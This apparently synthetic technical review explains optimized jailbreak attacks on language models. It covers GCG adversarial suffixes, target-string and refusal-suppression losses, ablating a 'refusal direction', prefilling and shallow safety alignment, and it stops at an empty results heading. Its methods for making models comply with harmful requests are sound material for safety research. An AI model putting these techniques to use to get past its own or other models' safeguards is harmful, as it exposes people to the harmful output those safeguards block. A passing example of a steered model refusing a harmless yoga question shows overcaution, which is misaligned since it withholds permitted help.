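# Refusal suppression as a jailbreak objective, in output text and in internal representations

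## How optimized jailbreaks work and what refusal looks like inside a model

A large language model is a program that continues text. It splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers turn such a model into a chat assistant by training it further on example answers or on people's preferences between answers. Part of this is safety training, which is meant to make the model refuse requests for harmful material while still following ordinary instructions. Most refusals open with one of a few stock phrases, such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry".

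A jailbreak is an input that makes a safety-trained model answer a request it would normally refuse. People wrote the early ones by hand, often as role-play scenarios. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) automated the process in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Their method leaves the request unchanged and appends an adversarial suffix, a short and usually meaningless string whose tokens a search program chooses. The program searches for tokens that minimize a numerical objective, and researchers have proposed different ones. Most attacks use the improbability of a fixed compliant opening, such as "Sure, here is". Some add a penalty on refusal phrases. Others ignore the output text and minimize how strongly a pattern tied to refusal appears in the model's internal computation.

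### The suffix as an optimization problem

Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *TROPT*, a software framework for this kind of search, write the problem in a general form. For requests p₁ to p_N with targets y₁ to y_N, and with only a suffix to choose, it reduces to:

best suffix = the t that minimizes L(M(p₁ + t), y₁) + … + L(M(p_N + t), y_N)

Here M is the model, L is the loss (the number to minimize), and the plus sign inside the brackets joins two pieces of text. The optimizer, which does not appear in the formula, is the procedure that searches for t. Ben-Tov and Sharif count the requests and targets as a fourth part, but attacks vary the model, the loss and the optimizer most, and a researcher can largely change one of these three without changing the others.

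Researchers often change several things at once. Ben-Tov and Sharif complain that new optimizers come with their own models, settings and objectives, so nobody can tell what the optimizer contributed. Similarly, if a paper introduces a new objective together with a faster search and reports more jailbreaks than an older attack, the objective may have contributed nothing to the gain.

The standard loss is target-string likelihood. Let x be the whole input (request plus suffix) and let y₁, y₂, …, y_H be the tokens of the compliant opening. The probability that the model produces the opening is a product, with each token conditional on what came before:

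p(opening | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_H | x, y₁, …, y_H₋₁)

Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum:

L = −log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁) − … − log p(y_H | x, y₁, …, y_H₋₁)

Suppose the opening has three tokens, with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. They contribute 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30 to the loss, for a total of 3.10. Most of the loss comes from the least likely token, so changing the suffix can reduce the loss most by making that token more likely. The loss reaches zero only if the model is certain to produce the opening word for word. It does not include anything the model writes after the opening.

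Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the optimizer that Zou and colleagues introduced, improves a suffix by swapping one token at a time. An attacker on an image classifier can change every pixel slightly, but a token can only be replaced with another token, and testing every replacement at every position would take too much computation. GCG therefore uses the gradient of the loss (the rate at which the loss changes as the input changes) to estimate which replacements are likely to lower it. It computes the exact loss for a sample of those, keeps the single swap that gives the lowest loss, and repeats the process from the new suffix. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, works similarly but fixes in advance which position to change at each step, whereas GCG compares swaps across all positions.

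That small difference had a large effect. When Zou and colleagues used four optimizers to try to make Llama-2-7B-Chat output exact harmful strings, GCG succeeded on 57% of the strings, AutoPrompt on 3% and the other two on none. When a loss gives weak results, the cause may therefore be the search method more than the loss.

GCG needs white-box access, meaning the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients and internal states. With black-box access, the attacker sees only what the model returns, which may be just the generated text. An attack on a closed commercial model therefore has to use a gradient-free search or reuse a suffix found on an open model, which may not work on the closed one.

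### What counts as a success

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempted requests on which an attack succeeded. Success is commonly measured in two ways. Refusal-string matching counts a response as a success if it contains none of the phrases on a list of typical refusals. Judge-scored ASR instead uses a judge, a model or classifier that reads the request and the response and labels the response harmful or harmless. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (Cakar, Guan and Kehe, 2026) reports both figures, which is good practice because a response can avoid every listed phrase and still contain nothing harmful. Judges also make mistakes. A blind human audit in *Escaping Alignment* (2026) found that only 14% of the jailbreaks one judge had flagged on a small model were harmful, compared with 79% for another judge.

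Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability of success, which depends on the criterion of harm, the population of requests and the conditions of the attack. The judge is only a proxy for the criterion. If one attack scores 65% and another 40%, the first is the better attack only if both figures estimate comparable quantities and the judge measures them properly, and a significance test can't make unlike quantities comparable.

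A suffix's success rate also depends on which requests and models it is tested on. A suffix is universal if it works on requests that were not used to optimize it. Zou and colleagues optimized one suffix against Llama-2-7B-Chat using the summed loss over 25 harmful requests, and it worked on 88% of those requests and 84% of 100 new ones. Transfer means that a suffix works on a model that was not used to optimize it. When they tested a suffix optimized on four open models with 388 new requests, it worked on 47.4% of them for GPT-3.5, 29.1% for GPT-4 and 1.8% for Claude 2, all commercial models of 2023. But *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) uses "intra-model transfer" for new requests and "inter-model transfer" for new models, so "transfer" alone can refer to either.

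Attack success rates also depend on the number of attempts. A best-of-N attack makes N attempts at each request and counts a success if any of them works. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sampled up to 10,000 superficially altered versions of each prompt and reached an ASR of 89% on GPT-4o. Similarly, on a small scale, Zou and colleagues counted a request as broken if at least one of their four suffixes worked, which raised the ASR to 86.6% on GPT-3.5 and 46.9% on GPT-4.

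A best-of-N success rate is not directly comparable to a single-attempt rate, because the gap between them depends on how success is spread over the requests. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of N attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. An attack that always works on half of the requests and never on the other half scores 50% with one attempt and still 50% with five. An attack with an even chance on every request also scores 50% with one attempt, but 97% with five. Chouldechova and colleagues found that as they made a model's sampling more random on 100 harmful requests, the average single-attempt rate stayed mostly flat until the highest settings, while the success probabilities of individual requests became much more varied.

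### Activations and the residual stream

All of these measures use only the model's output text. The argument for defining objectives inside the model depends on what happens between input and output.

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, consists of a stack of layers, between 18 and 80 of them in the models that matter here. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer then computes two updates for each token position. The attention component brings in information from earlier positions, and the MLP component (a small feed-forward network) transforms what is already at the position. The layer adds both updates to the vector:

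vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention update + MLP update

An activation is the vector at a given layer and position. The residual stream is the running sum that each layer takes as input and adds to. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

Because the layers pass information to each other through sums, a researcher can ask whether a property of the input corresponds to a direction in this space, where a larger component along the direction means more of the property. Many interpretability researchers think language models represent a good number of concepts this way.

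### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for such a direction for refusal. They studied 13 open-weight chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3), with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model they took 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, recorded the activations, and computed a difference in means:

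r = (mean activation on harmful instructions) − (mean activation on harmless instructions)

They took the activations at the few tokens that the chat format inserts between the user's message and the answer. These tokens are the same for every request, and by that point the model has processed the whole instruction. This gives many candidates for r, one for each combination of layer and token position.

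Two interventions then test whether a candidate does anything. Directional ablation erases an activation's component along the direction. If r is rescaled to length one, the operation is

x′ = x − (x·r)r

where x·r, the dot product, measures how far x extends along r. The researchers apply it at every layer and every position while the model runs, so that the model can never represent the direction at all. Activation addition is the opposite test. It adds the original, unscaled difference vector to the activations at one layer, which moves a harmless request towards the place where harmful ones usually sit.

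A two-dimensional example shows the arithmetic, though real activations have thousands of dimensions. Suppose the mean harmful activation is (4, 5) and the mean harmless one is (1, 1). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit vector is (0.6, 0.8). A harmful request with activation x = (5, 5) has a component of 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7 along this direction. Ablation subtracts 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6) from x and leaves (0.8, −0.6). The component along the direction is then 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0, and the part of x at right angles to the direction is unchanged. Addition adds the difference (3, 4) to an activation, so it moves an average harmless activation from (1, 1) to the harmful mean, (4, 5). Ablation does not move a harmful activation to the harmless mean, because it sets the component to zero and the harmless mean has a component of 1.4.

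Arditi and colleagues chose among the candidate directions using a quick measure of refusal that did not require generating whole responses. For each model family, they listed the one or two tokens that usually begin its refusals (for Gemma, the token "I"). They added up the probabilities that the model gives these tokens as the first token of its answer, and took the log-odds of the total P, log(P / (1 − P)), which is positive when a refusal is more likely than not. They call this the "refusal metric" and use "refusal score" for a separate measure based on string matching in finished responses. They selected the direction whose ablation gave the lowest average refusal metric on 32 harmful validation instructions, considering only directions that produced refusals on harmless instructions when added and whose ablation left the model's predictions on harmless instructions nearly unchanged.

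The researchers also excluded directions from the last fifth of the layers, because erasing a direction that close to the output might only stop the model from writing the word "I", and they wanted a more general effect. The selection still depends on refusal text. Of the directions that separate harmful from harmless requests, the procedure keeps the one that best controls the first token of a refusal, so objectives on output text and objectives on activations are less independent than they look.

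The selected directions came from layers between a quarter and just under four fifths of the way through the network. In nine of the 13 models, they came from the last token before the answer. For Llama-2 7B, ablating the direction gave an average metric of −5.3 on harmful instructions, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.5% that the answer begins like a refusal. Adding the direction on harmless instructions gave +5.9, or a probability of more than 99%. The addition test was less convincing for Llama-3 70B, where the metric was only +0.13, or about even odds.

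Arditi and colleagues then generated full responses to 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set. The unmodified models refused nearly all of them, while ablating the direction reduced refusals and produced responses that a safety classifier marked as unsafe. On 100 harmless instructions, adding the direction induced refusals, sometimes for absurd reasons. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. They therefore claim that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the same method on two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, except that it subtracts the mean over prompts that the model did not refuse from the mean over prompts that it did.

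Ablation seems to remove refusal without broadly damaging the model. Arditi and colleagues showed that an edit to the weights has exactly the same effect as ablation at run time, and they tested the edited models on standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Most scores changed by no more than noise. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to popular falsehoods, where every edited model lost between 1.0 and 5.9 points, perhaps because its questions on conspiracies and stereotypes resemble ones that models refuse.

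The judge-scored results are less uniform. On HarmBench, another public test set, the edited Qwen 7B complied with 79.2% of harmful requests, about the same as with GCG suffixes optimized separately for each request (79.5%). The edited Llama-2 7B complied with only 22.6% when given its default system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), and with 79.9% without it. The explicit safety rules in that prompt do not explain this gap on their own, because the same prompt lowered the edited Qwen 7B's compliance only to 75.5%. So in at least one model family, a model without its refusal direction could still withhold the requested content in most cases. Arditi and colleagues call their work an existence proof and say that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" as much as refusal. Later studies, such as *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*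 (2026), find distinct directions for different kinds of refusal.

### What a suffix does to the direction

An adversarial suffix can change a model's activations only by changing the input text. Arditi and colleagues studied this effect for one suffix that reliably jailbreaks Qwen 1.8B. They ran 128 harmful instructions that the model normally refuses, each alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. They measured the cosine similarity between the activation at the last token before the answer and the refusal direction (how closely the two point the same way, regardless of their lengths). The similarity was high for the instructions alone and with random suffixes, but with the adversarial suffix it fell to about the level of harmless instructions.

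They also traced part of the mechanism. Attention is made up of many heads, each of which draws information from particular earlier tokens. The eight heads that contribute most to the refusal direction normally draw on the harmful instruction. When the adversarial suffix was added, they drew on the suffix instead, and their contribution to the direction dropped. Random suffixes did not have the same effect, so the added text alone does not explain the result. But this comparison covers only one adversarial suffix on one small model. In a broader study, Ball and colleagues used 10,000 GCG suffixes for each of four models and found that the suffixes that work on new requests are mainly those that push activations strongly away from the refusal direction.

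If successful suffixes tend to suppress the refusal direction, an optimizer could try to suppress it directly. Cakar and colleagues keep GCG's search but replace its target-string loss with one computed from the activation's component along r. They suggest that this objective "may generalize better to unseen harmful prompts", because researchers compute the direction from many varied requests, while a target string repeats the wording of a single one.

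"Generalize better" can mean three things in this literature. Cakar and colleagues use it to mean that a suffix works on new requests, which is universality. Others mean that it works on new models. The argument from many requests does not help there, because each model has its own activation space and a direction computed in one has no fixed meaning in another. It can also mean that the attack still works against a new defence, such as an input filter or retraining that changes how the model represents refusal. A loss could do well on one of these and badly on the others. In their activation experiments, Cakar and colleagues tested suffixes on held-out requests to the same Llama-2 model they had optimized against, so the results are evidence only about new requests.

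## The case for maximizing the likelihood of a compliant opening

An attacker wants a harmful answer, so the obvious objective is the probability that the model gives one. Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, write this ideal down as an "oracle" objective:

oracle loss = −log [sum of p(y | x) over every harmful response y]

Here x is the request plus the suffix. Nobody can compute the sum, because even a single request has a vast number of possible harmful answers. An attacker could instead maximize the probability of one complete answer, but Zou and colleagues rejected that option. Many other answers would serve equally well, and the model may be more likely to produce some of them. A complete answer also fits only one request, and they wanted a suffix that works on many.

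They settled on a compliant opening as a compromise. Every response that starts with the opening counts towards its probability:

p(opening | x) = sum of p(opening + continuation | x) over every continuation

But the sum includes harmless continuations too, so the objective is useful only if a model that has begun to comply usually continues.

The opening also has to be long enough. Zou and colleagues point out that a suffix could make "Sure" a likely first token by telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke, so they chose openings that repeat the request. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024) reports a related problem on Gemma-7B, where the judge often did not rate the rest of the response as harmful even when the search made "Sure" the first token.

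The attacker can compute this loss in one pass over the request, the suffix and the opening, which gives the probability of every token in the opening. The attacker can therefore compare two suffixes without generating answers or using a judge. The loss is also differentiable, as GCG's search requires, unlike a judge's yes-or-no verdict. *Snare* (2026), a paper on defences, treats it as a "differentiable proxy for the discrete jailbreak objective". The attacker doesn't have to choose a layer or collect activations, and can use the same opening as the target on several models at once. A gradient-free search can use the same loss wherever a model's interface returns token probabilities.

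Zou and colleagues found that asking a model to start with "Sure, here's" worked far less well than their optimized suffixes. Adding the instruction raised their success rate from 1.8% to 5.7% on GPT-3.5 and from 8.0% to 13.1% on GPT-4.

### Shallow safety alignment

Zou and colleagues observed that a compliant opening seems to switch a model into a "mode" where it goes on to answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that this happens because safety training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few output tokens, which they call shallow safety alignment. In the extreme case, training reduces the probability of a harmful answer's first token to zero but leaves the rest unchanged. The model then never gives the answer on its own, but would complete it with certainty if something else supplied the first token.

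To test this, they took harmful answers to 330 requests and compared a chat model with its base model (the same model before chat and safety training) at every token of each answer. They measured the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities, which is zero when the probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. For both Llama-2 and Gemma, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later on.

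Even a base model looks much safer when its answer begins with a refusal. The Llama-2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but when Qi and colleagues started its answer with a stock refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. Safety training can therefore achieve most of its effect by making such phrases likely, and little in the training teaches the model to refuse after a harmful beginning. People who write example answers don't normally begin a harmful answer and then refuse. When training rewards a model for its own responses, a model that already opens with refusals almost never produces a harmful beginning that could be penalized.

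The most direct test of whether models continue from a given opening is prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first tokens of the answer and the model writes the rest. Llama-2-7B-Chat almost never produced harmful output without prefilling, but it did so in 42.1% of cases when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, 56.1% with 20 tokens and 57.0% with 40. Even with 40 tokens, then, the model did not continue harmfully in 43% of cases. The tokens came from actual harmful answers, which probably give the model more to continue from than a polite opening does.

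Qi and colleagues then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 examples in which a refusal follows the beginning of a harmful answer. They also included ordinary instructions in the training data to preserve the model's normal behaviour. If the standard attack exploits shallow alignment, this training should weaken the attack.

| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
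| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, the same 330 requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, requests from AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |

GCG became weaker, which supports their account. But on the same requests, it kept half of its success while prefilling lost more than nine tenths. If the suffix only produced the opening, both attacks should have weakened about equally. The suffix may also keep the model from refusing later, since it stays in the input while the model writes the whole answer. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) finds that information flowing from the suffix is necessary and mostly sufficient for a GCG jailbreak, and relates this to the finding that alignment concentrates on the first generated tokens.

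It is less clear how shallow the alignment of newer models is. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models' alignment as shallow, but the work it cites for this is from 2024. Zhu and colleagues found that newer models in 2024, such as Gemma-2, often produced the target opening and then failed to fulfill the request. They suspect developers had already begun to train models for this situation.

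### Low loss and failed attacks

The main objection to target-string likelihood is that a suffix can achieve a low loss and still fail. Take a target of ten tokens and two suffixes, A and B. With suffix A, the first token has probability 0.01 and the other nine have 0.99 each. With suffix B, all ten have probability 0.6. The mean losses are:

A: [−log 0.01 − 9 × log 0.99] / 10 = (4.61 + 0.09) / 10 = 0.47

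B: −log 0.6 = 0.51

The optimizer selects A. But under greedy decoding, where the model always writes its most likely token, B reproduces the whole target, because a token with probability 0.6 is always the most likely one. With A, the model starts with a different token, most likely the first word of a refusal. The nine high probabilities don't help, because each applies only if the model has already written the earlier part of the target.

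The loss correctly measures how likely the model is to produce the exact target. When the model samples its tokens, that probability is 0.9% under A and 0.6% under B, so A is better by this measure. But an attacker doesn't need the exact target. The answer starts with a compliant token 60% of the time under B, compared with 1% under A, and may then continue in words that differ from the target.

In *Don't Say No*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024) call this problem token shift. In a pilot experiment, they ran GCG with the standard loss, sampled 50 suffixes at regular intervals and measured each one's success rate. Neither the most successful suffix overall nor the most successful one from the last step had the lowest loss. The last-step result held whether they measured success by refusal-string matching or with the HarmBench judge.

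The pilot shows that the loss ranks suffixes imperfectly, but not why, because the plots show only the total loss, not the loss per token. *AmpleGCG* (2024) provides more direct evidence by examining suffixes that failed despite a low loss. For these suffixes, the later target tokens were at or near the top of the model's ranking, while the loss on the first token stayed high, as in suffix A.

One possible fix is to give early tokens more weight. Zhou and colleagues use weights that fall gradually from about 1 at the first token to 0.5 at the last. If these weights multiply each token's loss, the mean loss is 0.46 for A and 0.40 for B, so the optimizer now selects B. (Their printed formula multiplies the probabilities instead. After taking the logarithm, the weights would only add a constant to the loss, which wouldn't change which suffix has the lowest loss, so the implementation presumably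 differs.) However, *AmpleGCG* also reports that putting more weight on the first few tokens did not eliminate the failures.

Some attacks fail even when the response begins with the target opening, and no weighting can fix that. Zhu and colleagues ran 800 GCG attacks on four models and labelled the responses by hand, counting an attack as successful only if the answer was complete, on topic and realistic. About 90% failed. Attacks with lower loss met fewer direct refusals, but more of the responses promised an answer and then stopped, or drifted into something harmless, and the overall failure rate stayed above 80%. Failures remained common even when they prefilled the target opening, which is equivalent to a loss of zero.

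The loss can rule out bad suffixes but is poor at choosing among good ones. *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem* (2024) finds that suffixes with a high loss on Vicuna-13B usually fail, while successes and failures overlap among those with a low loss. Choosing among good suffixes matters more towards the end of a search. In one run by Zou and colleagues, transfer to black-box models improved while the loss was falling steeply, then got worse as the loss levelled off, which they read as possible overfitting to the source models.

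Averaging over requests causes a similar problem. Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, note that the loss stays above zero even on requests where the suffix already works. The optimizer can therefore keep lowering the loss on easy requests and neglect the hard ones.

### Loosening the target

An attacker can still use likelihood as the objective. The target may be too strict, and an attacker can relax it in several ways, including choosing openings that suit each model, as Zhu and colleagues do. *Guiding not Forcing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) identifies two unnecessary constraints in the standard loss.

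They call one the response pattern constraint. A jailbroken model might start directly with "To make", but the loss demands "Sure, here's how to make". The constraint's size is the difference between two losses:

response pattern loss = loss on the prescribed opening − loss on the opening the jailbroken model really uses

The other constraint is the token tail constraint. Even after the first few tokens have determined that the model will comply, the loss still penalizes later differences from the target's wording or format, such as a bold heading. Wording and format vary between models, so fitting them can make a suffix specific to the source model.

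Yang and colleagues remove the response pattern constraint by stating the desired opening in the prompt, and the token tail constraint by computing the loss on only the first few target tokens. They also place the optimized text before the request instead of after it. They optimized on 20 requests, tested on 200 others with the HarmBench judge, and averaged the success rate over seven target models. Because they removed each constraint separately as well, it is possible to see which one mattered:

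| Constraint removed | Transfer from Llama-3-8B | Transfer from Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 18.4% | 20.5% |
| Token tail only | 14.1% | 18.6% |
| Response pattern only | 44.8% | 49.3% |
| Both | 50.3% | 49.9% |

Nearly all of the gain comes from removing the response pattern constraint. Shortening the loss doesn't help on its own, but it does help against some well-defended targets once the prompt states the opening. For example, with Llama-3 as the source model, shortening the loss raised the success rate against Llama-2 from 4.7% to 21.0%. Stronger models remained difficult to attack, and the success rate against GPT-4 reached only 13.5%.

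The most effective change was therefore to the prompt, and the loss was still a target-string likelihood. The optimized text must also contribute something, since Zou and colleagues gained so little from asking for an opening, but none of the four conditions used the new prompt without the optimized text. The baseline was also unstable. Its success rate on Llama-3 itself averaged 31.5% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 27.6 points.

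Xiao and colleagues' later comparison suggests that the loss matters less when the prompts are alike. Their input template states the desired opening, apparently for every method they test. On the five target models that appear in both papers, with Llama-2 as the source, the average success rates in Yang and colleagues' results are 27% for GCG and 65% for the guided method, a gap of 38 points. In Xiao and colleagues' results they are 49% and 60%, a gap of 11 points. A broader search, with better selection among the suffixes it finds, helped more than the looser loss did. It raised GCG's average over all seven of Xiao and colleagues' targets from 52.5% to 69.7%, while the guided method without it averaged 59.1%. These numbers come from a preprint in which one appendix table still has placeholder standard deviations, so they need confirmation.

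These results offer an alternative explanation for the success of attacks that penalize refusal phrases, such as Zhou and colleagues' attack. Suppose that one suffix makes the model comply in its own words with probability 0.9, which leaves 0.1 for "Sure". Another suffix makes the model refuse with probability 0.9 and also leaves 0.1 for "Sure". The first token adds 2.3 to the standard loss in both cases, even though the first suffix nearly always works and the second usually fails. A refusal penalty would distinguish the two, but so would a prompt that specifies the opening. A model that complies would then mostly use the specified words, so a low probability for them would usually mean a refusal.

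If the prompt change and the refusal penalty repair the same defect, the penalty may add little once the prompt has fixed it. Testing this requires comparing a guided attack with and without the penalty, since an improvement over plain GCG could come from the prompt alone. Zhou and colleagues' attack also reweights the target tokens, so its baseline should keep the reweighting and remove only the penalty.

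## The case for penalizing refusal text

People suppressed refusals with ordinary instructions before anyone wrote a loss function to do it. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) describes two simple kinds of jailbreak prompt. Prefix injection tells the model to begin its answer with a given compliant phrase. Refusal suppression forbids apologies, disclaimers and the words most common in refusals. These rules mention nothing harmful and look like the style instructions that chat models learn to follow.

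Wei and colleagues explain both prompts through competing objectives. Developers train a chat model both to follow instructions and to be safe. The user's rules forbid the usual words of a refusal, so following the rules makes those words less likely. Once the answer has begun without them, the model tends to continue, because abrupt reversals are rare in its training text. When the researchers inverted the rules, the prompt worked less well, so the content of the rules mattered, not only the presence of extra text.

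Optimizing a suffix to make a target string more likely has the same goal as a prefix-injection prompt, and adding a loss that makes refusal phrases less likely has the same goal as a refusal-suppression prompt. A model can ignore an instruction about wording, but an optimizer can measure how likely the refusal phrases still are and keep searching for text, meaningful or not, that makes them less likely.

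### Few refusals, many answers

The argument for such a loss is that refusals vary much less than compliant answers. A model can answer a request for instructions with a numbered list, a story or a block of code, and can start each in many ways, but it refuses most requests in the same few words. *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026) finds that models consistently begin refusals with one of 23 prefixes, whether or not they go on to explain. Arditi and colleagues needed only one or two possible first tokens per model family for their refusal metric.

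If refusals are few, an attacker can approach the "oracle" objective, the total probability of a harmful answer, from the other side. Suppose that every response is either a harmful answer or a refusal. Then the two probabilities sum to one, and

oracle loss = −log p(harmful answer) = −log(1 − p(refusal))

The right-hand side needs only the probability of refusal, which a short list of phrases might capture.

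Unlike the standard loss, this loss distinguishes the two suffixes. It is zero for the suffix that makes the model comply in its own words and −log 0.1 = 2.30 for the one that makes it refuse 90% of the time.

That is a strong assumption, though. A response that changes the subject neither refuses nor gives a harmful answer, but the refusal loss still counts it as a full success.

### The loss in Don't Say No

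Zhou and colleagues built their attack, Don't Say No (DSN), around this idea. They start from a list of refusal phrases. For each phrase k and each position i in the response, let q(k, i) be the probability that the model writes the phrase there, given the text before it. The refusal-suppression loss adds up a penalty for every combination:

refusal loss = sum over k and i of −log(1 − q(k, i))

The sum covers several positions because a model can begin with a polite phrase before it refuses. These positions extend only over the length of the target opening, so the loss does not penalize a refusal that comes later in the answer.

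The penalty itself, −log(1 − q), is the unlikelihood loss. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* to stop language models from repeating themselves. A simpler way to discourage a phrase would be to reverse the sign of the usual loss and minimize log q. Both expressions fall as the phrase becomes less likely, but they reward different parts of the fall:

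| Probability of the phrase (q) | log q | −log(1 − q) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.11 | 2.30 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.01 | −4.61 | 0.01 |

Lowering the probability q of the refusal phrase from 0.9 to 0.5 turns a near-certain refusal into an even chance, but reduces log q by only 0.59 and the unlikelihood loss by 1.61. Lowering q from 0.5 to 0.01 reduces log q by 3.91 and the unlikelihood loss by 0.68. At 0.01, the model hardly ever writes the phrase and the unlikelihood loss is close to zero, but log q has no lower limit. Lowering q further, to 0.0001, reduces log q by another 4.61 and affects at most about one response in a hundred. With equal weights on the refusal and compliance terms, that change improves the objective as much as raising the probability of the compliant opening from 1% to 100%.

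The gradients show the same pattern. A model gives each token a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. For a single token, the slope of log q with respect to the token's logit is 1 − q, while the slope of the unlikelihood loss is q. At q = 0.9 the slopes are 0.1 and 0.9, and at q = 0.01 they are 0.99 and 0.01. Minimizing log q therefore pushes hardest on phrases that the model is already unlikely to use. The form of the penalty affects which suffixes a gradient-guided search such as GCG tries, as well as which one it keeps.

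Summing the penalty over phrases also weakens it when refusals are spread across many phrases. If a model puts probability 0.9 on one refusal phrase, the penalty at that position is 2.30. If it spreads the same 0.9 evenly over nine phrases, each contributes −log 0.9 = 0.105, and the total is only 0.95, although the model refuses just as often. Applying the penalty once to the combined probability would give 2.30 in both cases. The loss therefore works best when refusals are concentrated on very few phrases, which is a stronger condition than having every refusal phrase on the list.

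DSN keeps the target-string likelihood alongside the penalty, with the weights that make early tokens count more. These weights follow part of a cosine curve, so they fall slowly at first and faster towards the end of the opening. If w₁ to w_H are the weights, the combined objective is, in effect:

DSN loss = −w₁ log p(y₁ | x) − … − w_H log p(y_H | x, y₁, …, y_H₋₁) + α × refusal loss

where α sets how much the refusal penalty counts.

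The two parts overlap more than they seem to. Let p be the probability that the model starts with "Sure" and q the total probability that it starts with a refusal token. Since the two cannot add up to more than one, q is at most 1 − p, and so

−log(1 − q) ≤ −log p

At the first token, the refusal penalty cannot exceed the unweighted target loss. If "Sure" is 90% likely, refusals have at most a 10% probability, and the penalty is at most 0.11. The refusal term adds information mainly when "Sure" is still unlikely, because otherwise the penalty differs little between suffixes. This could happen early in a search, or throughout it if the model tends to comply without starting with "Sure".

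### What DSN's experiments establish

In the version published in the Findings of ACL 2025, Zhou and colleagues report that DSN outperformed the baseline attacks, reached state-of-the-art success rates, and worked well on new datasets and black-box models. The paper's title mentions only refusal suppression, but the method described in the abstract combines it with the cosine schedule.

Comparing GCG with the full attack can't separate the effect of the refusal penalty from that of the weighting, which may account for most of the difference by repairing token shift. In their 2024 preprint, Zhou and colleagues varied α, including a value of zero, which removes the penalty and keeps the weighting. They show those results only in plots, and their tabulated comparison is between GCG and the full attack.

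The experiments show that the combination improves on the standard loss, but they don't give a firm figure for how much the refusal penalty adds to the weighting. The inequality above suggests that the penalty should add less as the weighting gets better at making the first target token likely, since both changes act on the same few tokens. A large gain from adding the penalty on top of the weighting would be good evidence for the penalty, while a small one would suggest that most of DSN's advantage comes from a better version of the target-string objective.

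### Penalizing refusals after the opening

DSN has little effect when a model produces the whole opening and then declines, which is a common way for attacks to fail. *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies its penalties to the text that follows the opening.

Their loss has two stages. For the first, they collect refusals from the target model itself, by giving it the request with random suffixes, and then penalize one refusal at a time:

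stage one = −log p(opening | x) + α × log p(refusal | x, opening)

The second term is the probability that the model gives this refusal after writing the opening. When the loss stops improving, the search moves on to the next refusal.

The second stage starts once the model produces the target opening. By then the remaining danger is what Xu and colleagues call a pseudo-harmful output, which complies only in appearance. In their example, the model writes a program whose name promises something dangerous but whose code is safe. The second stage penalizes whatever the model has just written after the opening:

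stage two = −log p(opening | x) + β × log p(observed continuation | x, observed opening)

If refusals reappear for several steps in a row, the search returns to stage one.

The second stage has no description of a harmful answer to aim for. It moves the model away from one harmless continuation, but the next may be equally harmless. The penalty also does not itself distinguish harmless text from harmful text, so it makes sense only if the search stops once it finds a harmful answer.

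Both stages minimize the plain log-probability of a refusal, an unbounded form that DSN avoids. The optimizer can therefore keep lowering the loss by making an already unlikely refusal even less likely. A small α limits this but does not eliminate it, and switching to another refusal when progress stalls may also help.

One reason to accept the unbounded form here, which Xu and colleagues do not discuss, is that their penalty applies to whole sentences, while DSN's applies to short phrases. If a refusal has 20 tokens, each with probability 0.5 given the ones before it, the entire text has probability 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. An unlikelihood loss on the whole text would be about 0.000001 and would give the optimizer almost no gradient. The log-probability is −13.9 and changes noticeably when any token's probability changes.

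But penalizing long refusal texts creates a counterpart to the token tail constraint in the standard loss. An optimizer can make a particular 20-token refusal much less likely by getting the model to change a single word. If the model replaces "assist" with "help", the penalty falls, but the model still refuses.

### TAO-Attack's results

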